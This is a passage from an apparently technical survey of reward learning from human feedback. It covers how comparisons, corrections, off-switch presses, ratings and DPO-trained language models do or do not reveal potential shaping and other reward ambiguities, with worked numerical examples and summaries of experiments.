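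All of these results assume the partial-return model, in which people compare the rewards collected within each fragment. Most work on learning from comparisons uses this model, but it can make strange predictions when a fragment stops at a misleading moment. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because nothing bad has happened yet.

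Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge fragments by regret, which measures how far the actions fall short of optimal ones. The regret of a step is its optimal advantage with the sign reversed, and the regret of a fragment is the discounted sum over its steps. If every action has a single possible outcome, this sum equals

V(s₀) − [G + γⁿV(sₙ)],

where V is the optimal value. This is what the agent could have achieved from the start of the fragment, minus what it collected and what it can still achieve. The regret model uses the same formula for noisy choice as before but replaces each return with the negative of the regret.

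Shaping leaves regret unchanged because it leaves advantages unchanged. The small problem at β = 1 shows how much depends on the model:

| Preference | Judged by | Original table | Shaped table |
|---|---|---|---|
| "long" and "finish" over "short" | partial return | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| "long" and "finish" over "short" | regret | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| "long" over "short" | partial return | 0.269 | 0.971 |
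| "long" over "short" | regret | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| "finish" over "back" | partial return | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| "finish" over "back" | regret | 0.594 | 0.594 |

The two models agree about the complete trajectories in the first two rows. Knox and colleagues note that the models always agree when two fragments share a start state, both end in terminal states and involve no chance.

Someone who compares single steps by regret gives the same information as a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, so the comparisons reveal neither potential shaping nor successor redistribution. An observer who wrongly assumed that the comparisons were based on partial return would mistake advantages for rewards.

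### A constant added to every reward

A different weakness of comparisons between equal-length fragments is that they cannot detect a constant c added to every reward. Under the partial-return model, the constant adds c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) to the return of each n-step fragment, so the difference between the two returns stays the same.

In a task that never ends, this does no harm because the constant is itself a shaping term. A potential of −c / (1 − γ) in every state adds γΦ − Φ = c to each reward. In a task that can end, however, the potential must be zero at terminal states, so a constant is no longer a form of shaping. It pays or charges the agent for every step before the end and can change the best policy. The returns from A in the small problem show the effect:

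| Constant c | "short" | "long" and "finish" | Never finishing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.1 | −10 | "short" |
| 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 0 | "long" and "finish" |
| 1 | 2 | 3.7 | 10 | never finishing |

Comparisons between behaviors of different lengths reveal the constant. With β = 1, a person prefers "long" and "finish" to "short" with probability 0.690 if c is 0, 0.846 if c is 1, and 0.475 if c is −1. The theorem on complete trajectories uses such differences in length to rule out a constant in tasks that can end. If all trajectories from a state have the same length, comparisons between them do not reveal the constant, but it also does not affect the best policy.

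The observer can also lengthen a fragment that ends early by adding empty steps after the end and fixing their reward at zero. Knox and colleagues use this method but consider it imperfect because it assumes that people attach no value to the time after the task. That may be wrong if finishing frees the agent to do something else useful. Other researchers have normalized the learned rewards, kept them small or forced all episodes to the same length. Knox and colleagues object that these researchers did not explain what their choices assume about the person's wishes.

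The regret model does not have this problem. With c = 1, an agent in B could earn 10 by moving back and forth forever, so finishing for 3 has a regret of 7. A person who judges by regret would prefer "finish" to "back" with probability 0.001 rather than 0.594. Regret comparisons detect a constant that changes the best behavior, but they miss the shaping term. Shaping can be detected with equal-length comparisons by partial return, although these miss the constant.

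### Two meanings of "identifiable"

Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons by regret identify the reward, but comparisons by partial return do not in general. This is compatible with the theorem that comparisons of fragments by partial return determine the reward of every possible step, because the two results have different goals and assume different data.

Knox and colleagues count learning as successful if the inferred reward and discount factor produce the same optimal policies as the true ones. Both the original table and the shaped table pass this test, so their result for regret does not imply that anyone could tell the two apart. The proof uses only the highest-ranked fragments. A fragment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so these fragments show which actions are optimal in each state, even without noise.

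Their data consists of all pairs of fragments of one fixed length, and they require success for every possible length and every task. The observer does not know the discount factor. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues, by contrast, allows fragments of any length, including empty ones, and assumes Boltzmann noise and a known discount factor. Each failure that Knox and colleagues find for partial return depends on dropping one of these assumptions. If the comparisons have no noise, the ranking does not show whether the gamble is worth taking. A constant added to every reward cannot be detected when all fragments have the same length.

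Comparisons of single steps alone can't show which route is best in the small problem, because that depends on the discount factor γ, and the rewards for single steps contain no information about γ. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of comparisons to train language models treat each answer as a single step.

Identifiability, as Knox and colleagues define it, is therefore enough for acting well in the same task, but comparisons based on regret cannot show whether a person values reaching B for its own sake.

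### Which model fits people better

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out how people judge fragments. The participants learned a game about driving a delivery van across a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars of imaginary money, hitting a sheep lost 50, and every move cost a dollar or two in gas, with small bonuses for coins and penalties for roadblocks. The participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step fragments. The researchers selected many pairs on which the two models disagree.

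The researchers removed 58 people who did poorly on a test of the rules and 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. They measured each model's fit by its average prediction error (cross-entropy loss), where lower is better. Random guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. These scores mean the models typically gave probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 56% to the choices people made. Regret fits best, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

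In another test, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the fragment that improved the van's prospects more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. This is good evidence that they consider more than the rewards inside a fragment, at least in a simple game whose rules they have just learned.

A more flexible model made the best predictions, with a loss of 0.55. It assigns separate weights to the fragment's return and to the values of its start and end states. Partial return corresponds to weights of 1, 0 and 0, and regret to 1, −1 and 1. After scaling, the fitted weights were 1, −0.53 and 0.94, so people seemed to give the end state's value almost full weight but the start state's only about half.

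Under the regret model, the potential of the start state cancels because it lowers both the fragment's return and the value that the model subtracts. With the estimated weight of −0.53 on that value, only about half of the potential would cancel. Comparisons between fragments with different start states could then reveal part of the potential, provided the observer knew the weights. The estimate comes from a single game, and the researchers could make it only because they knew the true reward.

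Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from the preferences and tested the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 1 is optimal. With enough data, both models led to nearly optimal policies, but the regret model needed less. When the researchers removed the fragments that ended early, the partial-return model scored −12.7 and the regret model scored 0.999. The unknown constant explains the partial-return model's low score, since any error in the gas cost per move amounts to adding a constant.

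The regret model assumes that people can recognize good decisions, which is less likely when they know little about the task. The learner also has to estimate optimal values for each candidate reward, which slows learning. In simulations, assuming regret when the preferences came from partial return did more harm than the opposite mistake.

### Changing what people judge

If the information in a comparison depends on what people judge, a researcher might try to influence what they judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They taught everyone the same rewards and changed only how people expressed their preferences.

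One group saw each fragment's partial return on the screen and another saw its regret. Neither group was told to use the number. In a second experiment, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities. In a variation, they trained on the delivery game and then gave their preferences in a game about a spaceship. The simplest change was to the question's wording. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while the others read either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?".

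| Intervention | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in the same game | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in a different game | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | no clear change |
| Changing the question | 9 | slightly (p < 0.05) | not significantly |

Showing the quantity is impractical outside an experiment because it requires already knowing the reward. Training and rewording are practical, but the groups were small and the statistical tests compared individual judgments, so a few unusual people could have influenced the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people. There was also less room for improvement, since the control group in that experiment already followed the regret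 model more closely than the trained group followed partial return.

To detect the shaping term, an observer would want people to judge immediate outcomes. Asking about decision-making encourages judgments that hide the term. But closer agreement with partial return does not guarantee a better learned reward. After training in the delivery game, people followed the partial-return model more closely, yet the rewards learned from their preferences led to comparatively poor policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return.

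When outcomes involve chance, people might make a third kind of judgment, one that considers both the rewards in a fragment and the prospects at its end, and gives credit for good luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this the change in expected return, and it equals the negative of regret when outcomes are deterministic. To encourage this kind of judgment, they added tunnels to the delivery game that sent the van to a random exit, and asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The answers moved significantly closer to the regret model instead, so even a carefully worded question may not elicit the intended judgment.

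## Corrections, other feedback and combinations of sources

People often show what they want without answering a question. They push a robot's arm aside, reach for the off switch or praise a good move. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one model for all of these kinds of feedback. They argue that a person who switches a robot off has made a comparison, because that person could have done nothing.

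The model needs two ingredients for each kind of feedback. The choice set contains the options the person picked from, whether or not anyone listed them. The grounding function translates each option into robot behavior, so that a reward function can score it. An instruction such as "avoid the rug" has no return of its own, for example, but the trajectories that stay off the rug do, and the model scores the instruction by their average return. The person then picks option c with probability

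P(c) = exp(βG(c)) / Σ exp(βG(c′)),

where G(c) is the expected return of the behavior that c stands for, and the sum runs over all options. Jeon and colleagues warn that the choice set is the risky part, because nobody observes which alternatives a person had in mind.

Shaping changes the score of an n-step option by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If this shift is the same for every option, it cancels in the formula and the choice reveals nothing about the potential. For any kind of feedback, the Φ(s₀) term cancels if the options share a start, and the γⁿΦ(sₙ) term vanishes if they run to completion. The end term also cancels if all options have the same length and end in the same state. This assumes that people score options by the rewards collected. If they judge by regret, their choices never reveal the potential.

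### Physical corrections

A person who pushes a robot arm moves it at only one moment, so the observer has to decide what the push means for the rest of the path. Jeon and colleagues take the options to be all the pushes the person could have given at that moment. They interpret each push as a path by bending the planned path smoothly through the new point while keeping its start and end in place. Every option then has the same endpoints and number of steps, so these corrections cannot reveal the potential, even if the path stops far short of a terminal state. In their example of a robot that crosses a room with a rug, all the bent paths end at the goal, so a correction also carries no information about the goal's value.

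Other models allow a correction to change where the trajectory ends. Suppose the robot in the small problem is about to take "short" and a person redirects it to "long". If both options run to the end of the episode, the person has compared a return of 1.8 for "long" with 1 for "short". With β = 1, the log-odds of the correction, log(P / (1 − P)), are 0.8 under both the original and the shaped table. If the observer instead cuts "long" off at B and scores it by its partial return, the log-odds are 0 − 1 = −1 under the original table and 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 under the shaped one.

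The push looks the same in both cases, so the observer has to guess which comparison the person made. Research on corrections mostly suggests that people look ahead. Losey and Bajcsy (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, assume that a person intervenes because the robot is doing the task wrong, and they use the intervention to change how it does the rest of the task. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) assumes that the person has a whole trajectory in mind and may need several pushes to convey it.

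Suppose the person does think ahead, but the observer fits partial return to the first step. The person makes the correction with log-odds of 0.8, so the observer concludes that the reward for "long" is 0.8 higher than the reward for "short", when in the original table it is 1 lower. The observer has measured the difference between the two advantages, 0 and −0.8. Jeon and colleagues mention a variant of their model that would avoid this mistake, in which the options are single actions and the person scores them by their optimal action values.

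### Switching off

Jeon and colleagues represent switching the robot off as a trajectory that follows the robot's path up to that moment and then stays in place until a time limit. They represent doing nothing as the trajectory the robot was going to follow. The two trajectories start the same way, but whether the halted one counts as complete depends on how long the robot stands still.

Suppose the robot has taken "long" and is about to "finish" when the person decides whether to switch it off. Standing still in B earns 0 in the original problem but 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 per step under the shaped table. These negative rewards gradually cancel the 4.5 that the robot received for arriving in B.

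| Steps the robot stands still in B | Probability of switching off, original table | Probability of switching off, shaped table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.142 | 0.937 |
| 1 | 0.142 | 0.905 |
| 9 | 0.142 | 0.486 |
| 49 | 0.142 | 0.145 |
| forever | 0.142 | 0.142 |

So with a short time limit, the model predicts that the off switch reveals the potential. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* also defines a halted robot as one that stays in place, but its analysis of unlimited data compares the full trajectory with only the part before the stop, as in the first row. If the person pictures the robot standing there indefinitely, they would switch it off with probability 0.142 under either table. An observer who used the first row's model would then infer a reward of 2 for "finish", even if the true reward was −3.

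A person may also stop a robot because they have lost patience with it. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, model stops this way. Their method learns one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. For stops, they add up how far each action so far has fallen short of the best one, with less weight on older mistakes. The probability of a stop at the current step is

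1 − exp(−λ × accumulated shortfall),

where a larger λ describes a less forgiving person. With λ = 1, a robot that takes "long" and then "back" faces a stop with probability 1 − exp(−0.38), or about 0.32. The shortfall of an action is its regret, so stop times cannot reveal the potential under this model.

### Rewards that a designer writes down

A designer who writes a reward function by hand may get it wrong for situations they did not foresee. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat the written function as a proxy, which gives evidence about the reward the designer has in mind. The designer chooses from all the proxies they could have written. Each proxy stands for the behavior it produces in the training environment, and the true reward scores that behavior.

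A designer who writes the shaped table, which gives 4.5 for reaching B, may not want the robot to reach B for its own sake. They may have added the potential only to speed up learning. The original table would produce the same behavior in training, so under this model the designer is equally likely to write either table.

The potential in the true reward also stays hidden, because the behaviors start in the same state and run to completion. A proxy that leads to "long" and "finish" has log-odds of 0.8 against one that leads to "short", whichever table is true. An observer could learn more by assuming that the designer meant every number literally, but designers' numbers are often wrong, which is the reason for using proxies.

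### Praise, blame and ratings

If a person reported the true reward of every possible step, no uncertainty about those rewards would remain. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) includes "descriptive" feedback, in which a person attaches a number to a type of state and action. That number could be the true reward, but the person might instead be rating how useful the action is for what comes later.

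Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so praise and blame do not seem to be reward labels. In their model, praise stands for the trajectory the robot took and blame for the one the person expected. If a person expects "short" and the robot completes "long" and "finish", the log-odds of praise are 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 under both tables. Praise after the first step could reveal the potential only if the person ignored what the robot could do next.

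A person's expectations may also depend on how capable the robot is. In that case, praise resembles the advantage of an action under the robot's current policy. If the robot picks actions uniformly at random, "long" has an advantage of about 0.19, so it deserves some praise. Once the robot has learned the optimal policy, "long" has an advantage of zero and is no better than the person expects. Shaping does not change either number. Skalse and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy determine the reward only up to potential shaping and successor redistribution, just as the optimal advantages do. Watching how praise changes as the robot improves therefore does not help to find the potential.

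Ratings on a scale need an extra assumption about how the rating depends on the return. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* maps every possible rating of a trajectory to that same trajectory, so the choice formula gives all ratings the same score and therefore the same probability. Baur and colleagues assume that the person forms a noisy impression of the return and compares it with a series of thresholds.

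If "good" means a return above 1.5, then in their model a person calls "long" and "finish" good with probability 0.574 and "short" with probability 0.378, under either table. For a clip that ends in B, the probability is 0.182 under the original table and 0.953 under the shaped one. If the thresholds are unknown, ratings of complete trajectories, like comparisons, cannot reveal a potential that is equal in all start states, because adding a constant to every return and every threshold leaves all ratings unchanged.

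### Picking the best segment

Jeon and colleagues also suggest a form of feedback they call credit assignment, in which a person sees a trajectory and picks the fixed-length segment with the highest reward. The segments usually start and end in different states, so under the partial-return model this feedback is well suited to finding the potential.

Suppose the robot takes "long" and then "finish", and the person picks the better of the two steps. Under the original table, the rewards are 0 and 2, and the person chooses "finish" with probability 0.881. Under the shaped table, the rewards are 4.5 and −3, and the probability falls to about 0.0006. If the person sees many trajectories, their choices link the rewards of all possible steps and so determine them up to a constant added to every reward. In the small problem, this constant is not a shaping term, so the potential is fully known.

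The difficulty is again how people understand the question. Someone who judges decisions rather than rewards would find both steps optimal and choose each with probability 0.5. Jeon and colleagues propose the method only as a hypothetical example, so they have no data on how people would answer. The delivery game in the previous section suggests that at least some people would consider future prospects.

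### What several sources leave open together

A robot may learn from demonstrations in the factory and from corrections and emergency stops later on. If these sources are independent given the reward, their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities. A change to the reward that leaves each of these probabilities the same also leaves the product the same. If the change alters the predictions for even one source, enough data from that source will reveal it. The only changes that the combined data cannot detect are therefore those that no source can detect on its own.

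Skalse and colleagues call two sources incomparable if each can detect some change that the other misses. Their Theorem 4.1 states that combining incomparable sources X and Y gives strictly less ambiguity than either source alone. In the proof, X misses every change that the combination misses, so the combination is at least as informative as X. Because the sources are incomparable, Y detects some change that X misses, so the combination is strictly more informative. The same argument works with X and Y reversed.

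One example combines the optimal action values with the returns of complete trajectories. The action values can be used to identify the potential, but they don't show successor redistribution. That redistribution can be detected from complete returns, although a potential that is zero in the start states cannot. To go undetected by both sources, a potential would have to satisfy Φ(s) = γE[Φ(S′)] for every action in every reachable state. Its largest absolute value would then be at most γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, the potential would have to be zero everywhere. The two sources together therefore determine the reward of every reachable step.

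Once there is enough data, adding a second source does not help if it misses every reward change that the first one misses. Comparisons of complete trajectories miss only changes to unreachable steps and shaping with the same potential in all start states. Demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational agent miss all of these changes too, so with unlimited data they add nothing to the comparisons. Skalse and colleagues note that most kinds of data from a single environment seem to miss similar changes, and suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

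In the small problem, a reward table fits the demonstrations of a Boltzmann-rational agent exactly when it has the following form for some values of Φ(A) and Φ(B):

- "short": 1 − Φ(A)
- "long": 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A)
- "finish": 2 − Φ(B)
- "back": 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(B)

Adding comparisons between complete trajectories that start in A does not narrow down the potentials, because "long" has a return 0.8 higher than "short" in every table of this form. The correction from "short" to "long", scored to completion, does not help either, because its log-odds are 0.8 for all of these tables. Even with a million examples of each, we could not determine whether Φ(B) is 0 or 5.

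One kind of fragment comparison is enough to find Φ(B). If people see only the first step of "long" and "short" and compare them by partial return, the log-odds in favor of "long" are −1 + 0.9Φ(B). How often they choose "long" therefore determines both Φ(B) and the reward for "finish".

Φ(A) is still undetermined, because both fragments start in A. A comparison of the single steps "finish" and "back" would determine it, since the log-odds are 2 − 0.9Φ(A). In general, each such comparison gives one equation, and each nonterminal state has one unknown potential. A task with a thousand nonterminal states would therefore need at least a thousand different comparisons, unless the observer assumed a simpler pattern for the potential.

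### What experiments with mixed feedback measure

Which type of feedback narrows down the reward most can depend on the amount of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the teacher makes no mistakes. With unlimited data, comparisons between any two trajectories leave the smallest set of possible weights, because demonstrations and corrections compare only trajectories that start in the same state, and emergency stops compare a trajectory only with a halted version of itself. Comparisons lose their advantage over corrections if all episodes start in the same state. But with only five queries of each type, demonstrations leave the smallest set, because each one implies that the chosen trajectory is at least as good as many alternatives.

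Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let an algorithm choose between demonstrations and comparisons in simulated grid worlds: demonstrations helped most at first, and comparisons helped most later. They also taught a robot arm to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. A proxy reward worked in two training environments but left many possible weights that led to bad paths elsewhere. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, all the remaining weights gave the best path in the two training and two test environments. Different kinds of feedback can therefore complement each other well when the reward has only three unknown weights. The example does not test whether they can find a potential, because the observer never considers rewards with a separate number for each state.

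Baur and colleagues tested combinations with more flexible reward functions and simulated feedback. On three small grid worlds, they used the EPIC distance to measure how far each learned reward was from the true one. The best single type of feedback gave distances of 0.593, 0.413 and 0.622, while all four types together gave 0.481, 0.383 and 0.520. However, EPIC ignores potential shaping, so a smaller distance does not mean that the method found the potential. The combination also had more data. When they kept the total amount of data equal, one informative type of feedback often did better than a mixture on these grids.

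Baur and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler one that learns a separate reward from each type of feedback and averages the results. On one grid, the averaged reward led to a policy that scored 55, while joint learning scored 100, which is approximately optimal. They attribute the failure to differences in scale and shaping between the separate rewards. But if each learned reward were a positive multiple of the true reward plus a shaping term, the average would have the same form and lead to the same optimal policy. The poor result must therefore involve other errors, such as rewards that were wrong in different places because the feedback was limited.

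### When one source has the wrong model

The rule for combining sources assumes that the observer models each one correctly. In the small problem, a wrong model can make the ambiguity seem to disappear. Suppose the observer has demonstrations, complete comparisons and the correction from "short" to "long". The person who made the correction was thinking ahead, but the observer scores only the first step. The observer therefore sets −1 + 0.9Φ(B) equal to 0.8 and concludes that Φ(B) is 2.

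If Φ(A) is zero, this gives rewards of 1 for "short", 1.8 for "long", 0 for "finish" and −2 for "back". The table fits all the data perfectly, but the potential of 2 is the optimal value of B in the original problem. The observer has mistaken the reward the agent can expect after reaching B for a reward for reaching it, and so wrongly concludes that the agent gains nothing from finishing.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when such mistakes are harmless. They distinguish the process that produces the data from the model the observer uses to interpret it. They consider a model that would be informative enough for the observer's purpose if it were correct. They prove that this model is still good enough when it is wrong exactly when the real process gives the same data as the model would after some harmless change to the reward.

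This result applies to an observer who has comparisons of many fragments. In a deterministic task, a person who judges fragments by regret makes the same choices as one who judges them by partial return under a shaped reward whose potential is the optimal value V. The shaped return is G + γⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀), which is the negative of the regret. An observer who applies the partial-return model to this person's choices therefore infers a reward with the correct optimal policy but the wrong potential. This agrees with the simulations by Knox and colleagues, in which this mistake did less harm than the opposite one. An observer who only wants the robot to act well in the same task may never notice the mistake, and collecting more of the same data would only make the observer more confident in the wrong potential.

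## Language models trained on preferences between answers

Raters who help train language models usually see two complete answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Both answers start in the same state and run to the end, so we cannot infer anything about a potential from the choice. The ambiguity is also larger than in the small problem, because these comparisons do not constrain the reward of any token before the last one.

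### Text as a Markov decision process

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) models this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each action adds a token. The dynamics are deterministic because the current text and the added token fully determine the next text. An end token finishes the answer and leads to a terminal state. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), so the return of an answer is the sum of its token rewards. The shaping term becomes Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and it leaves the raters' choices unchanged whether they judge by partial return or by regret.

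Suppose the prompt asks whether 91 is a prime number, and the only possible answers are "No" and "Yes", each followed by the end token. For the correct answer, "No", the reward is 0 for the word and 2 for the end token. For "Yes", the rewards are 1 and 0. The totals are 2 and 1, so at β = 1 a rater prefers "No" with probability 0.731. Shaping with a potential that is 3 after "No" and zero elsewhere changes the rewards for "No" and its end token to 3 and −1, but the total is still 2 and the probability is still 0.731. The word "Yes" has a higher reward than the word "No" before shaping and a lower one after.

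Shaping is also the only change to the rewards that leaves these comparisons the same, as the theorem on complete trajectories implies. Text allows a direct proof because each partial text has only one history. Suppose a change to the token rewards shifts the total reward of every complete answer to prompt x by the same amount, k(x). Let Φ(x) = −k(x), and for each longer text let Φ be −k(x) plus the sum of the changes to its tokens' rewards. Adding a token then raises Φ by exactly the change to that token's reward, which is the shaping formula. At the end of any answer, Φ is −k(x) + k(x) = 0, as it must be in a terminal state.

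In the small problem, the agent can return to A, and the four rewards that fit a demonstrator's behavior depend on only two free numbers. In a text, different sequences of tokens never lead to the same state. We can therefore give every token before the end any reward, then choose the end token's reward to restore the answer's total. Any account of which words the raters value fits the data if it gives each answer the right total. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses this freedom to give a model feedback on individual tokens by adding a shaping reward.

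### Direct preference optimization

In the standard method, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually its own earlier version. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities. The objective is the expected reward minus τ times this divergence. The best policy gives answer y the probability

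π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved this equation for the reward:

r(x,y) = τ log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + τ log Z(x).

Here τ is the penalty weight, written β in the paper on direct preference optimization (DPO); using τ avoids confusion with inverse temperature. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible answers, but Z(x) is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels. DPO therefore skips the reward model and adjusts the language model until the differences between log ratios fit the raters' choices.

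Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a constant f(x) for each prompt x. They prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same preferences and the same best policy under the KL penalty. Exactly one reward in each equivalence class has Z(x) = 1 for every prompt, and DPO selects it. If the reference model answers "No" and "Yes" equally often and τ = 1, DPO learns probabilities of 0.731 for "No" and 0.269 for "Yes", and the log ratios are log(0.731 / 0.5) = 0.380 and log(0.269 / 0.5) = −0.620.

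| Reward function | "No", end token | "Yes", end token | Totals | Probability of preferring "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 2 and 1 | 0.731 |
| Potential of 3 after "No" | 3, −1 | 1, 0 | 2 and 1 | 0.731 |
| 10 added to each answer | 10, 2 | 11, 0 | 12 and 11 | 0.731 |
| Selected by DPO | 0.380, 0 | −0.620, 0 | 0.380 and −0.620 | 0.731 |

The reward function DPO selects depends on the reference model as well as the raters. If the reference model already answered "No" 90% of the time, the scores would be 0.065 and −0.935, even if the raters' preferences were the same.

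None of this harms training. On a summarization task, GPT-4 chose the DPO model's summaries over human-written ones in about 61% of cases, compared with 57% for a model trained by the standard method.

### What the score of a token means

DPO as first presented treats a whole answer as one action. But the log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the DPO score also splits into token scores. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived what they measure:

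τ log[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Here V is a soft value that takes the KL penalty into account. The right-hand side is the token's reward after shaping with V as the potential, so the score is an advantage.

In the original version of the example, the value is 1.620 at the prompt and 2 after "No", because the end token's reward of 2 is still to come. The score of "No" is 0 + 2 − 1.620 = 0.380. In the version with rewards of 3 and −1, the score is 3 − 1 − 1.620, which is again 0.380. *TreeBoN* (2024) likewise describes the token log ratio as invariant under shaping. This invariance makes the score well defined, but it also means that the score cannot show how the reward was divided between the tokens.

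Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested whether token scores can be used to find mistakes. They took a summary of a forum post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 dollars and the position from entry-level to management. The trained model gave low scores to the false tokens and similar scores to the rest. This result is promising, but it comes from one example and does not show that raters penalized those tokens. A rater who judged only the accuracy of the finished summary would cause the same drop, because the summary can no longer be accurate once the mistake appears.

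### Implicit process rewards

A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution. Labeling every step is expensive, so some researchers derive the scores from results alone. *AgentRM* (2025) samples 16 complete attempts at each task and trains a language model so that the log ratio of an attempt matches the progress score from the environment. Each step's log ratio then serves as its process reward. If the true reward comes only at the end, this log ratio estimates how much the step improved the agent's prospects. Without that assumption, we cannot tell from the results which step earned the reward.

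Unlike preferences, progress scores are comparable across tasks, so they contain the per-prompt constant. But log ratios cannot always represent it. If the reference model gives "No" and "Yes" a probability of 0.5 each, and both deserve a score of 1, the trained model would have to give each a probability of 0.5 × e, or about 1.36, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) measured how well implicit scores locate errors on ProcessBench, a test of step-by-step reasoning. One earlier method, Implicit PRM, averaged an F1 score of 23.8 out of 100 when it judged each step by the log ratio of the whole text up to that point. Using only the tokens within the step raised the score to 25.4. Both procedures convert a log ratio into a probability of correctness, which assumes that zero separates right from wrong. The shaping ambiguity is a reason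 to doubt that assumption, but limited data and imperfect training could also explain the low scores.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a language model to judge individual steps. The method inserts a plus sign after each step assumed correct and a minus sign after the first one assumed wrong, then adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to these signs. If the model gives three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 of being correct, an error at step 2 scores log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33, whereas no error scores about −2.07. Training a process reward model on these scores requires no human labels. The reward model can distinguish steps that comparisons of complete answers cannot, but it measures what the language model judges to be correct rather than what raters value.

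### Rewards read from a model's own probabilities

Other methods infer a reward from models trained only to reproduce text. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, the log probability of a token in such a model equals its task reward plus a change in value. The value terms telescope, so the method removes them by shaping and measures the token rewards against a chosen baseline. These rewards can be useful for training, but their size at each token depends on the baseline.

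The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an "endogenous reward" based on logits, the raw numbers that a model computes for all possible next tokens and then converts to probabilities. The method assumes that the training text comes from near-optimal writers. It treats the logits as action values and subtracts the value of the next state to get a reward. Adding a constant c to all the logits after some text leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it raises the reward of the next token by c and lowers the reward of the previous token by the same amount. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues identify this shift with the potential. The rewards for a complete answer add up to its log probability plus a number that depends only on the prompt, so the shift cannot change the ranking of answers to the same prompt.

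The survey also covers a model that learns token-level action values directly from preferences. The preferences cannot determine those values either without an assumption about which tokens receive the reward.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares two models, Llama and Gemma, by treating the difference between their log probabilities as a relative reward for a given prompt. Very rare tokens distort this measure. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million, the difference is 6.9, although both models almost never write it. The researchers therefore multiply the difference by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces this token's score to about 0.0000035. A token with a probability of 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in the other scores 0.21. The multiplier varies between tokens, so it can change their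 ranking. The weighted score shows where the models' behavior differs noticeably, but it is no longer equivalent to the original relative reward.

### Auditing a model by inferring its reward

An auditor may want to know what a model learned to pursue but have no access to its reward model. In several audits, auditors compare the trained model's answers with those of an earlier version and look for a reward that explains the difference.

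Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models to avoid toxic language and then tried to recover the reward used in training. Their reward function is a weighted sum of a model's internal features plus a constant, and they fitted it to the difference in reward between a non-toxic and a toxic answer. The constant cancels in this difference, so the fit cannot determine it. The recovered rewards classified 84.2% of texts correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, which was slightly better than the original reward. An exact copy could not be more accurate than the original, so the high accuracy shows that the recovered rewards detect toxicity well, not that they match the original reward.

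In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They assume that the reward depends only on the answer, which leaves one constant for all prompts instead of one for each prompt. That assumption is plausible for toxicity but less so for helpfulness, since "No" can be right for one question and wrong for another. Judging a single text also requires a threshold, which they set using separate validation data. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, predicted probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average for pairs and 9 for single texts.

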